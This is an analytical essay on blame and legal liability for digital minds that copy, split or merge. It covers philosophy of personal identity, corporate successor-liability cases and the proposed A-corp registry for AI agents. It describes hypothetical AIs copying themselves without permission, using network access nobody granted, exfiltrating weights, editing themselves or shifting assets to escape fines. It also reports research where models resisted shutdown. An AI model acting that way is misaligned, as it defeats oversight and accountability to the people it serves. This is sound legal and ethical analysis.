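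This would allow a copy made during the command to own the command without being the accountant. The March copy is a harder case. If an action is someone's own whenever it fits their values and character, the March copy owns the July offence, but so does any ambitious stranger who dislikes licences. To exclude the stranger, a theory of ownership must require some historical connection between the act and the later mind.

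*Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* goes further in separating responsibility from identity. Sebo argues that even if each agent lasted only a few seconds, we would still be responsible for most, if not all, of our past actions. On this view, a copy can inherit responsibility as easily as anyone else. The March copy would still have a good case against being blamed, since it can't have been complicit in a plan that nobody had made when it was saved.

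### Why blame might fade

Khoury and Matheson offer a more exact link in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* They begin with twins, Barry and Larry. Barry robs a liquor store and kills its owner, and a video shows someone who could be either brother. Barry persuades the detectives that Larry did it, so Larry gets the punishment and blame that Barry deserves.

The case seems to show that blame depends on identity. Barry stays guilty because he is still the person who did wrong, while Larry is innocent because he is someone else. Khoury and Matheson set aside the claim about Larry and reject the idea behind the claim about Barry, that a wrongdoer stays as blameworthy as when he acted for as long as he is the same person. The philosopher Joel Feinberg expressed a view like the one they reject when he wrote that a man can "forever be 'to blame' for his faults".

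They suspect that part of the view's appeal comes from a confusion. If Barry is blameworthy on Monday, it will always be true that he was blameworthy on Monday, but it doesn't follow that he will always be blameworthy. Someone who is a fast swimmer at twenty will always have been a fast swimmer at twenty, but may be a slow one at seventy.

Their main argument depends on the difference between psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Two states of mind are directly connected if the earlier caused the later in the right way and they have the same content, as when a belief persists from one year to the next. Connectedness depends on how many such links there are, so it comes in degrees. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. Parfit counts a connection as strong if it has at least half the number of links that hold from one day to the next in nearly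 everyone's life. You are continuous with your two-year-old self because each year connects to the next, even though hardly any direct links remain between you and that child.

Leon is thirty and a ruthless conquistador when he massacres the people of an island. He drinks from its well and lives for another five hundred years, changing as gradually as anyone else does. At 530 he has the mind of a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the beliefs or desires that led to it. He is still the same person under the main biological and psychological theories of personal identity, because his body and mind have continued without a break. Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer blameworthy. They argue that blaming someone involves seeing a flaw in him, and by stipulation Leon no longer has the flaw.

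They consider several reasons for doubting this. A survivor might understandably blame Leon, but her blame could be reasonable given her evidence and still be mistaken. Leon might feel guilty if he learned his history, and such guilt can be admirable even when it is mistaken. He may well owe compensation, but people can owe it for benefiting from a wrong they did not commit. Someone could also insist that Leon stopped being the same person along the way. But if he changed in tiny steps, he would then be fully to blame at one moment and blameless at the next, despite having barely changed.

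On their own account, the blame for an act passes in full to a later individual who is maximally connected to the one who acted. It shrinks as the relevant connections disappear and reaches zero when none is left. They do not say that blame shrinks in proportion to the connections lost, or which connections count most.

This account works well for copies, because one mind can be directly connected to two later minds as easily as to one. It also settles the case of old snapshots, though Khoury and Matheson don't discuss them. Shriya-2 closely resembles the Shriya of July because both developed from the Shriya of March, but the July states caused nothing in her. So there is no direct connection between her and the criminal, just as there would be none between Barry and an equally ruthless Larry. Shriya-2 may have the flaw for which we blame the criminal, but on this account she is not to blame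 for the offence without that connection.

Their defence against the charge of leniency is less convincing for digital minds. They say that nobody can shed blame by doing charity work, because blame shrinks only when a person's underlying psychology changes, and people can't directly change their beliefs, desires and concerns at will. The accountant may be able to. If it could edit its own state, it could delete its ambition and within hours be as changed as Leon is at 530. Editing itself to escape blame would be a further wrong, but the edited mind would have no connection to that wrong either. A defender could say that self-inflicted changes don't count, but that gives up the idea that blame depends on what someone is like now.

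### Defending identity

Lee's *Personal Identity, the Temporality of Agency and Moral Responsibility* defends responsibility over time against someone who uses Parfit's view of persons as an excuse. In Lee's example, Rasko has murdered an old moneylender. When the police arrive, he tells them that they want an earlier stage of Rasko. He says that he remembers the murder and would have committed it himself, but that the police don't arrest people for evil thoughts.

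Lee answers that no momentary stage could commit a murder. An act takes time, and whether a shot was murder or an accident while cleaning a gun depends on what the shooter did before and after it. Agents also deliberate about their own futures. The agent who committed the murder must therefore extend through time, and the stage that pulled the trigger is responsible only because it belongs to that agent. Rasko at the time of his arrest is responsible for the same reason.

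Rasko could reply that the agent needed to last only long enough to fire the gun. Lee calls this arbitrary, because if psychological connections unite the stages that planned the murder and fired the gun, they should also unite every other stage connected with the murder, including the present one. A stranger who merely thinks like Rasko has no such connections, so he is not responsible. Lee concedes that on this view responsibility might weaken as the connections do, which brings his position close to Khoury and Matheson's.

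Lee does not consider branching, which leaves a gap in the argument when a copy is restored from an old snapshot. The accountant in March is connected to the July offence through the ambition that led to it, and the March copy is connected to the accountant in March. Tracing these connections back from July to March and then forward to the copy would make the copy part of the guilty agent. Lee needs to add that responsibility passes along these connections only forward in time from the offence.

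Sebastian Köhler, in *Moral Responsibility Without Personal Identity?*, also wants to keep the link between responsibility and identity. He argues that the trouble arises only for reductionist theories, which explain identity by other facts such as continuity of mind or body. Theories that treat identity as a further, basic fact avoid this trouble but have problems of their own. Köhler proposes that we explain the concept of personal identity by what we use it for, which he takes to be something other than describing facts. For example, calling Shriya-2 "the same person" might be partly a way of treating her as answerable. The principle that only the same person can be responsible would then survive, but the police could not use it to decide whether to arrest her, because calling her the same person would already be partly treating her as answerable.

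Shoemaker and Eric Olson hold that our identity may consist in biological processes that are irrelevant to responsibility. Gurba (2023) replies in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that any conception of our identity over time has ethical implications. One can agree with Gurba and still think that Shriya-2 is innocent, because identity could matter to inheritance, for example, without settling who is to blame.

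### Crimbot

A post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities tests these accounts with the story of a robot called Crimbot, who does something bad. Engineers copy his program into a new body of the same design, then wipe the old body and install a blameless program called Saintbot in it. The robot in the new body confesses. Punishing the old body would be absurd, so guilt seems to go with the program. But the engineers could load the program into any number of bodies, and the post's author doubts that all of them would deserve punishment for what one robot did.

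Suppose Crimbot 2 copies himself into internal storage every second and immediately loads himself back, while Crimbot 3 only pauses for as long as that takes. The two behave identically. But if guilt required the same program to stay in the same body without interruption, Crimbot 2 would be innocent of any offence a second after committing it.

Theories that tie a person to a continuously running machine fail this test. Connectedness passes it, because the earlier states cause the later ones even if they are briefly stored in between. Under connectedness, the robot in the new body is to blame and Saintbot is not. Every copy made after the crime is also to blame, so connectedness does not ease the author's doubt about numbers, but a copy restored from a state saved before the crime is blameless.

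The author then argues that because Crimbot's program determined what he did, and only circumstances keep the other copies from doing the same, we might as well punish every copy in advance. He concludes that no copy is guilty and that such robots are not moral agents. He suggests that human brains are different because they have no distinct layer of software that anyone could separate out. Schwitzgebel replied in the comments that an AI whose mind had evolved without explicit programming might also lack such a layer and still be possible to duplicate. One could also reply that, among the inspector's thousand runs, those that keep the rule have done nothing to punish, even if each run's program and circumstances fix what it does. People have long asked whether a human being can be guilty of an act that was determined, and copying does not make that question harder.

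### Thirty years later

The original accountant and the copy it made during the command are nearly equally to blame at first. Suppose the original stays at the shipping firm for thirty years, changes little and remains proud of the second salary. The copy leaves the rival firm after a year and becomes a teacher. It gradually forgets the command and comes to care about the rules it once broke. A third run, started unlawfully from the March file on the same day, also changes little.

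| What ties the deed to a later mind | Original, little changed | Teacher, greatly changed | March copy, little changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, with permanent blame | Full blame if it is the offender | Full blame if it is the offender | None on most theories |
| Memory | Full blame | None | None |
| Connectedness (Khoury and Matheson) | Nearly full blame | Little or none | None |
| Agency extended by connections (Lee) | Responsible | Weakly responsible, if at all | None, if connections count only forward from the deed |
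| Disposition to do the same | Full blame | None | Full blame |

Shoemaker's ownership criterion leads to the same verdicts as connectedness if the history it requires consists of lasting connections. The verdicts differ if a deed can remain someone's own after every trace of it is gone.

The disagreement about the teacher matters most. Pummer's version of Desert implies that reform doesn't reduce what the teacher deserves, and many people would feel that thirty good years should not spare one run the penalty when the other still faces it in full for the same command. Khoury and Matheson can answer that the two runs are no longer alike in the way that matters for blame. They treat good works only as evidence of a change of mind, so a court would need to check whether the teaching reflected one. With a digital mind, the court might be able to compare the recorded states directly, although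 someone would still have to decide which differences were morally relevant.

Two runs may also stay alike after they separate. *New in Draft* imagines duplicates who separated twenty years ago and have lived almost identical lives since, perhaps in parallel virtual realities. Schwitzgebel asks whether the death of one would be much like an ordinary human death, because it had lived independently for so long, or something less, because the other is so similar. For blame, time apart and similarity both seem to matter less than who caused what. Each duplicate keeps the blame it inherited from before the separation, as long as the connections last, but like Lefty and Righty, neither is to blame for what the other does later, however similar they remain.

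Calendar time may also be a poor measure of how much blame has faded. Schwitzgebel notes that AI persons might run ten or a hundred times faster than humans. A copy running at a hundred times the accountant's speed would live through thirty years in less than four months. If the accountant gave the command in July, then by a November hearing the copy could be a retired teacher who barely remembers the matter, while the original still remembers the plan clearly.

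## The company that divides after a crime

The law treats a company as a person, but a company can split, merge or dissolve by filing papers. Managers mostly reorganise companies for business reasons, but some do it during a prosecution, so courts have had to decide what happens to an offence when the offender changes form. Because the companies in these cases reorganised after the crime, they are more like the accountant that stole $40,000 and was copied by a technician a week later than the accountant whose only offence was copying itself.

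### Dissolution and merger in American courts

In American law, successor criminal liability is the rule that a company emerging from a reorganisation answers for the crimes of the companies that went into it. An early landmark is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Melrose Distillers, Inc. v. United States* (1959). Prosecutors had charged three subsidiaries of Schenley Industries with restraining trade and trying to monopolise it. Shortly afterwards the three companies dissolved and became divisions of a new company with the same ultimate owner. They then asked the trial court to drop the case on the ground that they no longer existed.

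The justices accepted part of this argument. Under federal law, a prosecution ends when a human defendant dies or when a corporate defendant dissolves, unless a statute keeps the case alive. But the antitrust law applied to corporations "existing" under the laws of any state, so the justices turned to the states where the companies had incorporated. In Maryland, a dissolved company continued to exist to pay its debts, and its dissolution did not end a pending proceeding. Delaware had a similar rule. The three companies therefore still existed long enough to pay a fine. The justices added that there was no more reason to let them escape criminal penalties than civil damages, since a company can't go to jail and can meet either liability only by paying money.

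This ruling is narrow. The companies lost because state law had kept them in existence, and the justices did not decide whether the prosecution could have continued under federal law alone.

Thirty years later, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on the case in *United States v. Alamo Bank of Texas* (1989). Central National Bank had repeatedly failed to report large cash transactions. Three or four years later it merged with Alamo, gave up its own charter and became an Alamo branch. Prosecutors charged Alamo, and the trial court fined it $750,000, suspending $500,000 of this in favour of three years' probation.

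Alamo argued that it had never intended to break the law and that the Constitution did not allow a court to punish it for another bank's crimes. The appeals judges thought these arguments missed the point, because under federal statute a state bank that results from such a merger "shall be considered the same business and corporate entity" as the national bank that went into it. They concluded that "Alamo is CNB", so the government was punishing Central National Bank (CNB) under a new name.

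Taken literally, this has the same problem with two claimants as Locke's theory. Texas had its own statute, which made the resulting bank a continuation "in entity and identity" of every bank in the merger. But if the resulting bank were identical to both Central and the old Alamo, those two would have been one bank all along, and they weren't. Legislators can ignore this because they use the language of identity only as a convenient way to pass debts and duties to the new bank. It is less clear that they can pass on guilt this way. The judges never reached that question because the statute had already determined whom they were punishing.

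Diamantis writes in *Successor Identity* (2019) that American successors are "always" liable, even if they have new owners, new managers and better safeguards. The main exception is that a firm that buys another's assets, without buying the company, usually does not take on its liabilities, though in some states it does when the sale amounts to a merger. Prosecutors can also choose to be lenient. Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* describes advice that the Department of Justice gave the oil services company Halliburton, which was considering an acquisition. The department said that buying the other company would not in itself make Halliburton liable for that company's past bribery, provided that Halliburton promptly identified any misconduct and reported it to the department.

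### Punishment must be personal

Continental lawyers start from the principle that punishment is personal, meaning that a court may punish only whoever committed the offence. This is close to Locke's principle that people answer only for what they did. The French criminal code contains a version of the continental principle, and until 2020 France's highest criminal court took it to mean that a company could not be convicted for what another company had done before the two merged.

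In *Carrefour France v. France* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether fining the surviving company violates this principle. In 2005, inspectors found anti-competitive practices at a supermarket run by a subsidiary of Carrefour France, which had obtained advantages from its suppliers out of all proportion to the services it gave them (Delvaux 2020, *La personnalité des peines dans le cadre de la « succession » de sociétés*). The ministry sued in 2006. In January 2009, a few weeks before the first judgment, Carrefour France, the subsidiary's only shareholder, absorbed it. A French appeal court later ordered Carrefour France to pay €60,000.

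French law classed this fine as civil, but it could have reached two million euros, and the European judges held that the protections for criminal defendants applied. They unanimously rejected the complaint as ill-founded. Carrefour France had taken over the subsidiary's assets, contracts and staff and had carried on the same business, so the subsidiary was "not really 'another'" company. The judges added that companies could avoid any fine by merging if the principle always applied to them in its strict form.

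Only the first of these reasons concerns who committed the offence. The second explains why a government would want to punish the successor, and it would apply equally if the successor were a stranger to the crime. The first also works better for Carrefour than for a copy, because the merger left only one company to fine. If the test is carrying on the same business, the accountant's original is plainly the thief, since it kept doing the shipping firm's invoices. A copy that found other work would have a good claim to be "another".

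French judges changed their own rule in November 2020. According to CREDA (2021), a business-law research centre in Paris, they reasoned that a company continues economically in the company that absorbs it. They also followed a 2015 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that liability for a fine passes to the absorbing company in a merger. Soulier Avocats' *Transfer of criminal liability in merger transactions* notes that the absorbing company can face only fines and forfeiture. In May 2024 the French judges extended the new rule to companies of every type.

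A Swiss judge has since decided the other way. The bank UBS took over its failing rival Credit Suisse in 2023, and prosecutors later charged UBS over organisational failures at Credit Suisse that had allegedly allowed money laundering in a scandal involving Mozambique. On 8 April 2026, a judge of the Federal Criminal Court ended the case. Swiss law has no rule on transferring guilt in a merger, and the law firm Schellenberg Wittmer reports that he considered this omission deliberate and therefore not a gap for judges to fill. In a statement quoted by Swissinfo, the court said that convicting UBS "would violate the principle of culpability" and conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights.

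The ruling may not last. It was not yet final when Taormina and Clavadetscher (2026) wrote about it in *Financial Crime 2026*, and in 2024 the same court had made UBS stand trial in Credit Suisse's place in a different case. It is also hard to reconcile with the Carrefour decision, which applied the same Convention. The reasons for the two mergers might explain the difference, since Carrefour France chose to absorb its subsidiary in the middle of a lawsuit, while the Swiss government pressed for the UBS takeover to prevent a banking crisis. The Centre de droit bancaire et financier, a Swiss centre for banking law, thinks this makes the ruling more convincing. But the reason for a merger shows only whether somebody was trying to escape liability, not whether UBS is Credit Suisse.

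### When a company splits

These cases all involve companies merging or dissolving into another, whereas a mind that copies itself is more like a company that splits. The law on splits is less settled, and the French judgments of 2020 and 2024 concerned mergers. Amauger-Lattes applies the older French rule to splits as well as mergers. No special provision covered either, so courts could not charge the companies that received the business with the offences of the one that had dissolved. A guilty company could therefore divide everything it had between two new companies, dissolve, and leave nobody to convict. A simple no-branching condition likewise leaves nobody to blame in the case of Lefty and Righty.

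Diamantis calls the American law on spin-offs, in which a company turns one of its divisions into a separate company, "a little less clear". In civil cases, the agreement between the two companies decides who takes on which liabilities, and the usual presumption is that a liability follows the line of business it came from. He doubts that criminal courts would accept such agreements, because a company could then choose who was guilty. He expects that both companies would remain liable and prosecutors could pursue either or both. He cites an environmental statute as a precedent, but no conviction of a company that had been part of the offender at the time of the crime, so his view is a prediction.

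The closest Diamantis comes to a real case is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose staff shredded documents about its client Enron. He quotes the legal scholar Kathleen Brickey, who mentions one account in which Andersen asked the government to let it spin off its Houston office so that prosecutors could charge that office alone. The government insisted that the whole firm was responsible. Brickey thought the plan would have been problematic anyway, because the Houston office had no separate legal identity when the shredding took place, so only Andersen could have committed the crime.

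The accountant's copy could use the same argument, since it did not exist as a separate run when the accountant broke the rule. In Andersen's case, though, the argument counts against the parent firm, which could not transfer its guilt to a part of itself it had just split off. Likewise, the accountant can't clear itself by blaming the copy. Whether a new Houston firm would also have been guilty is a separate question.

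### Diamantis's test

Diamantis thinks American law is wrong to make every successor liable. He imagines a small company where an employee has committed a crime without the executives' knowledge. A large company with excellent safeguards, also unaware of the crime, buys the small one and applies its safeguards there. Punishing the large company would be unjust, he argues, and it would reform nobody. It would not deter the right company either, because the buyer could not have prevented the crime. The rule also discourages successors from looking for old crimes, since finding one makes punishment more likely and fixing its cause does not reduce their liability.

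Jennings writes in *The Market for Corporate Criminals* that buyers in a merger can pass ordinary civil costs back to the seller by contract, but they can't pass back criminal punishment, which might ruin them. Businesses with a criminal past may therefore be hard to sell.

Diamantis would instead ask whether the successor shares the offender's "criminal identity", meaning the features of the organisation that caused or enabled the crime. A jury would identify those features and then decide whether the successor had inherited them. A successor without them would owe no fine, although it might still have to compensate victims.

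His main example is a bank called Fells Wargo, loosely based on the American bank Wells Fargo. Its staff have opened large numbers of accounts that customers never asked for. When executives discover this, they sell the wealth management division to another bank, rename their own bank "Fells Wargo Re-Established" and force out the chief executive. If the cause was a sales culture that pressed branch staff to open eight accounts for every customer, Fells Wargo Re-Established is still liable, because the new name changes nothing and replacing one person is unlikely to change the culture of a large bank. The bank that bought the wealth management division is not liable if that culture never reached the division.

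Diamantis supports the test with evidence about what people think makes an institution the same over time. In one set of experiments, psychologists described a fictional school in Nazi Germany. People were more likely to call it a different school if it had replaced Nazi ideology with ordinary academic subjects than if it had only changed its administrators. Diamantis infers that people would also see a company as a different one once it had lost the trait that made it commit a crime. The experiments support this only modestly, because they concerned schools, and people can call a school different and still blame it for what it did before.

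He also considers a version in which criminal identity comes in degrees. Suppose a bank failed to report cash transactions for three reasons: it had not trained its tellers properly, its branches could not share information, and its compliance staff did not take money laundering seriously. A successor that fixed two of these problems might bear about a third of the liability.

The obvious objection is that a company could commit a crime, keep the benefits, reform itself and start again. Diamantis replies that a company that had really reformed would not want to start again, and that one still inclined to do so would still have the trait that makes it liable. This reply covers repeat offenders, but a company could still commit one very profitable crime and lose only what it had to pay in compensation.

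The test resembles Khoury and Matheson's view that blame shrinks as the psychology behind an act disappears. Diamantis applies it only to punishment, so a reformed successor may still be the same company under its contracts. "Criminal identity" therefore looks more like a measure of how much of the offender's fault remains than a way to tell which company it is.

### Companies and copied minds

The judges' worry that companies could escape liability by reorganising also applies to digital minds. Schenley's distillers dissolved after prosecutors had charged them, and Carrefour France absorbed its subsidiary shortly before a judgment. A digital mind could reorganise itself far more easily, by starting a new run and stopping the old one. If the law treated that as the death of the offender, every digital offender could escape liability this way.

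Another useful guide is that a successor takes over the offender's property. A court could recover the stolen $40,000 from the copy, or from a company formed to hold the accountant's assets, without deciding who the thief is, as with the proceeds of Shriya's crime. Much of successor liability works like this. The fines in these cases resemble debts, which pass to whoever takes over the business. The Supreme Court's policy argument also depended on this resemblance, because it assumed that the offender could only ever pay money. Somebody could pause or delete a digital mind, so the argument does not justify everything a court might want to do to a copy.

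Under Diamantis's test, an exact copy and its original are both liable at first, because both have whatever trait led the accountant to steal or to copy itself without permission. Either could later clear itself by changing. The March copy has the trait too. But a company can't start again from a saved state, so Diamantis had no reason to say whether a successor must come from the offender as it was after the crime. Without that requirement, the March copy would be liable for an offence that its predecessor had not yet thought of.

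The comparison with a company fails on punishment, because a company feels nothing. The legal scholar John Coffee observed that "when the corporation catches a cold, someone else sneezes". The burden falls mostly on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong, and a court may accept this as a consequence of enforcing the law. A digital mind would suffer its punishment itself, so a court that wrongly convicted a copy would make an innocent conscious being suffer. The judges in the Carrefour case also distinguished companies from individuals, remarking that convicting one individual for another's offence would plainly violate the principle that punishment is personal. Anyone who relied on their decision to punish a copy would first have to show that the copy is not a different individual from the offender, which is the point in dispute.

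When Fells Wargo splits, some of its parts really are innocent of the decision to open false accounts, because the wealth managers opened none and may not have known about them. If a mind is copied after deciding to commit an offence, however, both runs inherit the decision. The copy's claim to innocence is therefore weaker than the wealth managers', although the copy has far more to lose if a court gets the answer wrong.

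## The AI agent that copies, splits and merges

In the merger cases, judges had to decide whether one company could be held responsible for another's crime, but they could look up which companies existed. Nobody keeps such a register of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose creating one. They would put AI agents inside a new kind of company that would be liable for what the agents do.

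In a story set in 2030, you tap a button to let Claude, Anthropic's AI, speed up your home internet. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on GPT-7, while a group of small, cheap Qwen models examines nearby routers. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on your door because your network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. An AI calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen models shut down months ago. To find out which AI did it, an investigator must first decide how many AIs were involved.

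### What counts as one AI

A human being's body, memories and plans normally stay together, so we can blame a person without asking which of these is responsible. An AI's parts can separate, so "one AI" could mean several things. It could mean the trained model, a large file of numbers called weights, which a provider can run for many users at once. It could also mean a running instance, which is a single conversation or task with its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. Or it could mean the persistent character, the recognisable personality that a model shows across conversations. A character might continue without its original model, because somebody could save its conversations and train a different model to behave the same way.

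Biologists have a similar difficulty with Pando, an aspen grove in Utah where about 47,000 genetically identical trunks grow from one root system. They can reasonably count it as thousands of trees, since felling one trunk leaves the rest standing, or as one organism, since the trunks share roots and genes.

Arbel and colleagues prefer to count agents by their goals. They define an agent as whatever acts to bring about a fairly coherent set of goals. It could be one instance or a group of instances running on several companies' models. Counting this way makes a large difference even for the Claudes in their story.

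| What counts as one AI | Number of AIs among Claude and its seventeen copies |
|---|---|
| Trained model | 1 |
| Running instance | 18 |
| Persistent character | 1, if they all keep the same character |
| Coherent set of goals | Between 1 and 18, depending on what each one is after |

Counting AI agents by their goals is hard in practice because nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its weights, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons. An agent can also change piece by piece, as it gets new instructions and memories and its developer updates its weights, until nothing of the first version remains. Someone who copies an agent must choose whether to copy only the weights, the weights and instructions, or the whole conversation as well.

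That last choice separates ordinary use of today's models from the accountant's offence. Users routinely start new instances, and someone who sets ten Claudes to compare flight prices breaks no law merely by starting them. Each begins with the same weights, but it doesn't inherit what another instance decided in an earlier conversation unless somebody passes on the record. A creation rule of the kind Bostrom and Shulman discuss would concern digital minds, and nobody has shown that these instances are conscious. A closer parallel to the accountant's offence is weight exfiltration, in which an AI copies its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control.

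### Thin and thick identity

Thin identification, one of two tasks that Arbel and colleagues distinguish, ties every action of an AI to a human principal, meaning the person or firm it works for. It resembles the rules that require banks to verify who their customers are. Principals have a reason to hide, and starting another Claude is far easier than stealing a human identity.

Thick identification sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a court can penalize the unit that misbehaved. Some legal scholars, such as Jack Balkin, think the law needs only to divide rights and duties among humans. Arbel and colleagues answer with the example of a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Sometimes Walmart should pay, but it would be perverse if the law could never punish the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have stopped it. AI agents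 also make decisions that no human reviews, and a human who reviewed them all would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

Their best illustration of why thick identity matters is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, and a court has to treat them as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will then confess to Betty's crimes, and may give her own savings to Betty before a court can seize them. To deter either twin, the court has to punish both, which means treating them as one agent.

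This test can separate the accountant from its copy without the difference in history that most theories of personal identity look for. If the accountant wants some run of itself to draw a second salary, no matter which, the two runs are one agent. If each run wants the salary for itself, they are two agents from the start, even though their minds are exactly alike. Arbel and colleagues call this kind of goal indexical.

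The test identifies whom to threaten, and that may not be the person who did wrong. In the second version of the twins' story, Anna might have had no part in the crime, but the court would still punish her because Betty cares about the result.

There is a little evidence about how present models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. When the researchers told the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies out of self-interest. That is a lot to infer from a change of wording, since telling a model it will never run again also makes the shutdown sound more final.

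### How an A-corp works

The company they propose is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans would own it and AIs would run it.

1. A human sets up the A-corp and discloses who owns it. Later changes of ownership take effect only once they are on the public record.
2. The A-corp receives a unique number. It can own property, including money and computing power, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.
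3. An AI manager receives a private key, a secret code that signs the A-corp's actions. Whoever holds the key can spend its money, bind it to contracts and settle its lawsuits.
4. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. (These are digital passes, and have nothing to do with Walker's tokens of a person.) One token might let an instance inspect network settings, and another might let an instance spend up to $100.
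5. Banks and other businesses check each signature against a public registry. If it is valid, the law treats the action as the A-corp's, whichever AI performed it.

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid responsibility for an employee who acted far outside the job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would not recognise any AI employee separate from the A-corp. In the home network story, investigators would trace the token that authorised the connection to a key, and the key to the A-corp and its owner. Similar digital signatures already protect web browsing and bank transfers.

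The owner would normally lose no more than the money in the A-corp. But courts could reach the owner's personal assets under existing rules if, for example, the A-corp had too little money for its risks or the owner used it to hide fraud. An owner who ordered a wrongful act would be directly liable for it.

### Why computing power gives the law leverage

The register handles thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on what they call the resource constraint thesis. An AI needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If AIs hold their resources through A-corps, a court that fines an A-corp makes its AIs less able to pursue their goals, so competent AIs will take care to avoid the fine.

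One objection to AI-run companies in general is that the threat of prosecution means little to an algorithm (The Next Web, 2026). The thesis is a reasonable reply because it doesn't require the AI to fear anything, just as a chess program doesn't need to fear losing its queen to protect it.

The same need is supposed to sort AIs into coherent groups without any official having to work out their goals. Suppose that one Claude holds an A-corp's key and has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first gives the second full access, the second may spend the money on the Copenhagen flight, and there will be no legal remedy because the signature was valid. The first will therefore grant a small power, such as comparing prices for a ride to the airport, and extend more as trust grows. If a manager misjudges its partners, they will waste the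 A-corp's money until it can no longer buy computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to be those whose managers pursue a consistent set of goals.

This prediction is based on how human firms behave, and they don't always fit it. A badly run company can survive for decades if somebody keeps paying its bills, and an owner could do the same for an A-corp. A failing A-corp would also harm other people before it collapsed. An online simulation that the three built, in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, gives the prediction only modest support, because an AI loses nothing real when it pays a simulated fine.

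The leverage also depends on the AI still needing resources after the offence. An AI that can achieve everything it wants in one harmful act has no reason to protect the A-corp's savings. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge catastrophic one-off harms as an objection to their scheme.

### Copying the accountant inside an A-corp

Suppose the shipping firm's owner sets up an A-corp with $50,000 and gives the accountant the key. Each run of the accountant costs $10,000 a year in computing power. The accountant starts an unlicensed run despite the $30,000 fine for doing so.

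If the copy works for the same A-corp, the A-corp pays the fine. Its $50,000 would have kept both runs going for two and a half years, but after the fine the money lasts only one year. The human owner also loses $30,000, even without knowing about the copying. The copy can't avoid the loss by arguing that it is a new person, because the A-corp's liability doesn't depend on whether it is one.

The copy might not need anyone's permission to join the A-corp. If the accountant's recorded state included the key, the copy started with it and can sign contracts as the A-corp. Their signatures would be identical, so the registry wouldn't show which run had signed. The owner could keep the key from being copied by storing it in a separate device that signs on request, but then the accountant would have to justify each request, and the copy might do so equally well.

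If the copy has its own A-corp, a fine on the original's A-corp doesn't affect it. Setting one up requires a human owner willing to appear on the register, which would deter some offenders. But if the accountant moves $40,000 to the copy's A-corp before the fine arrives, it has done what Anna did with her savings. Courts can often reverse transfers meant to cheat creditors, and successor liability might sometimes let them hold the copy's A-corp liable if it has taken over the business.

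An AI could also spread its assets over hundreds of A-corps, each too poor to pay much. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each one would be costly and would make the work harder to manage, noting that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. That may hold for everyday business, but human companies do put risky ventures into separate subsidiaries, and an AI would handle the paperwork much more easily.

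If the copy has no A-corp, there is no money to take from it. Arbel and colleagues compare weights stored in a secret folder to DNA in a test tube, harmless until somebody runs them. They expect sellers of computing power to prefer customers they can sue, so a copy without an A-corp would struggle to rent a computer. In this case the accountant rented the computer, and if it paid from the A-corp's account, investigators can trace the payment's signature back to the A-corp. If the copy then steals from a stranger and nobody can connect it to an owner, the stranger bears the loss.

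They accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI's car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer would rather not know whom he is dealing with. They therefore want the law to require AIs that take significant actions in public to be registered, and businesses to check that they are. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. The rules would still miss anyone who downloads a free model and runs it on a home computer, because there is no seller to check.

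### Automated companies in Argentina

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would let companies operate without staff. According to MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, the bill defines an "automated company" as one that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. The company would be liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause. It would also have to include "Automated" in its name, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

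Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approve of making the company pay, but in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) they call the naming rule "a label, not a leash". The bill does not provide for registries of AI-run companies, digital keys or disclosure of who ultimately owns them, so a victim may never find out which company's agent did the damage. Argentina's financial intelligence chief, however, told senators that the bill would give direct access for monitoring and tracing companies, according to La Nación's *Senado*. That might help an investigator, but not necessarily a victim who knows only the name an AI gave.

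The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that AIs are entering those systems anyway, and that registration at least gives them names and assets the law can reach. Their reply answers the worry about anonymous wrongdoing but does less to answer the worry about power, because an A-corp that obeyed every law could still grow rich and influential.

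Others fear that the owners will escape blame. Ricardo Nissen, who twice headed Argentina's companies regulator, told senators in August that the bill's main purpose was to let businessmen answer for nothing. That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced that the party would seek changes requiring automated companies to have responsible humans, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires had warned that an AI can run as many instances at once, which makes it harder to apply controls designed for people, and that owners too far removed from the consequences might cut back on supervision. At the start of October 2026, the bill was still before the Senate.

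### Who pays and who is to blame

An A-corp would prevent one kind of evasion that worried the judges in the merger cases. A digital mind that started a new run and deleted the old one would still owe the fine, because the A-corp would outlast both runs. Arbel and colleagues suggest treating the A-corp's survival as the AI's survival for many purposes, though they acknowledge that an instance might also care about its own survival.

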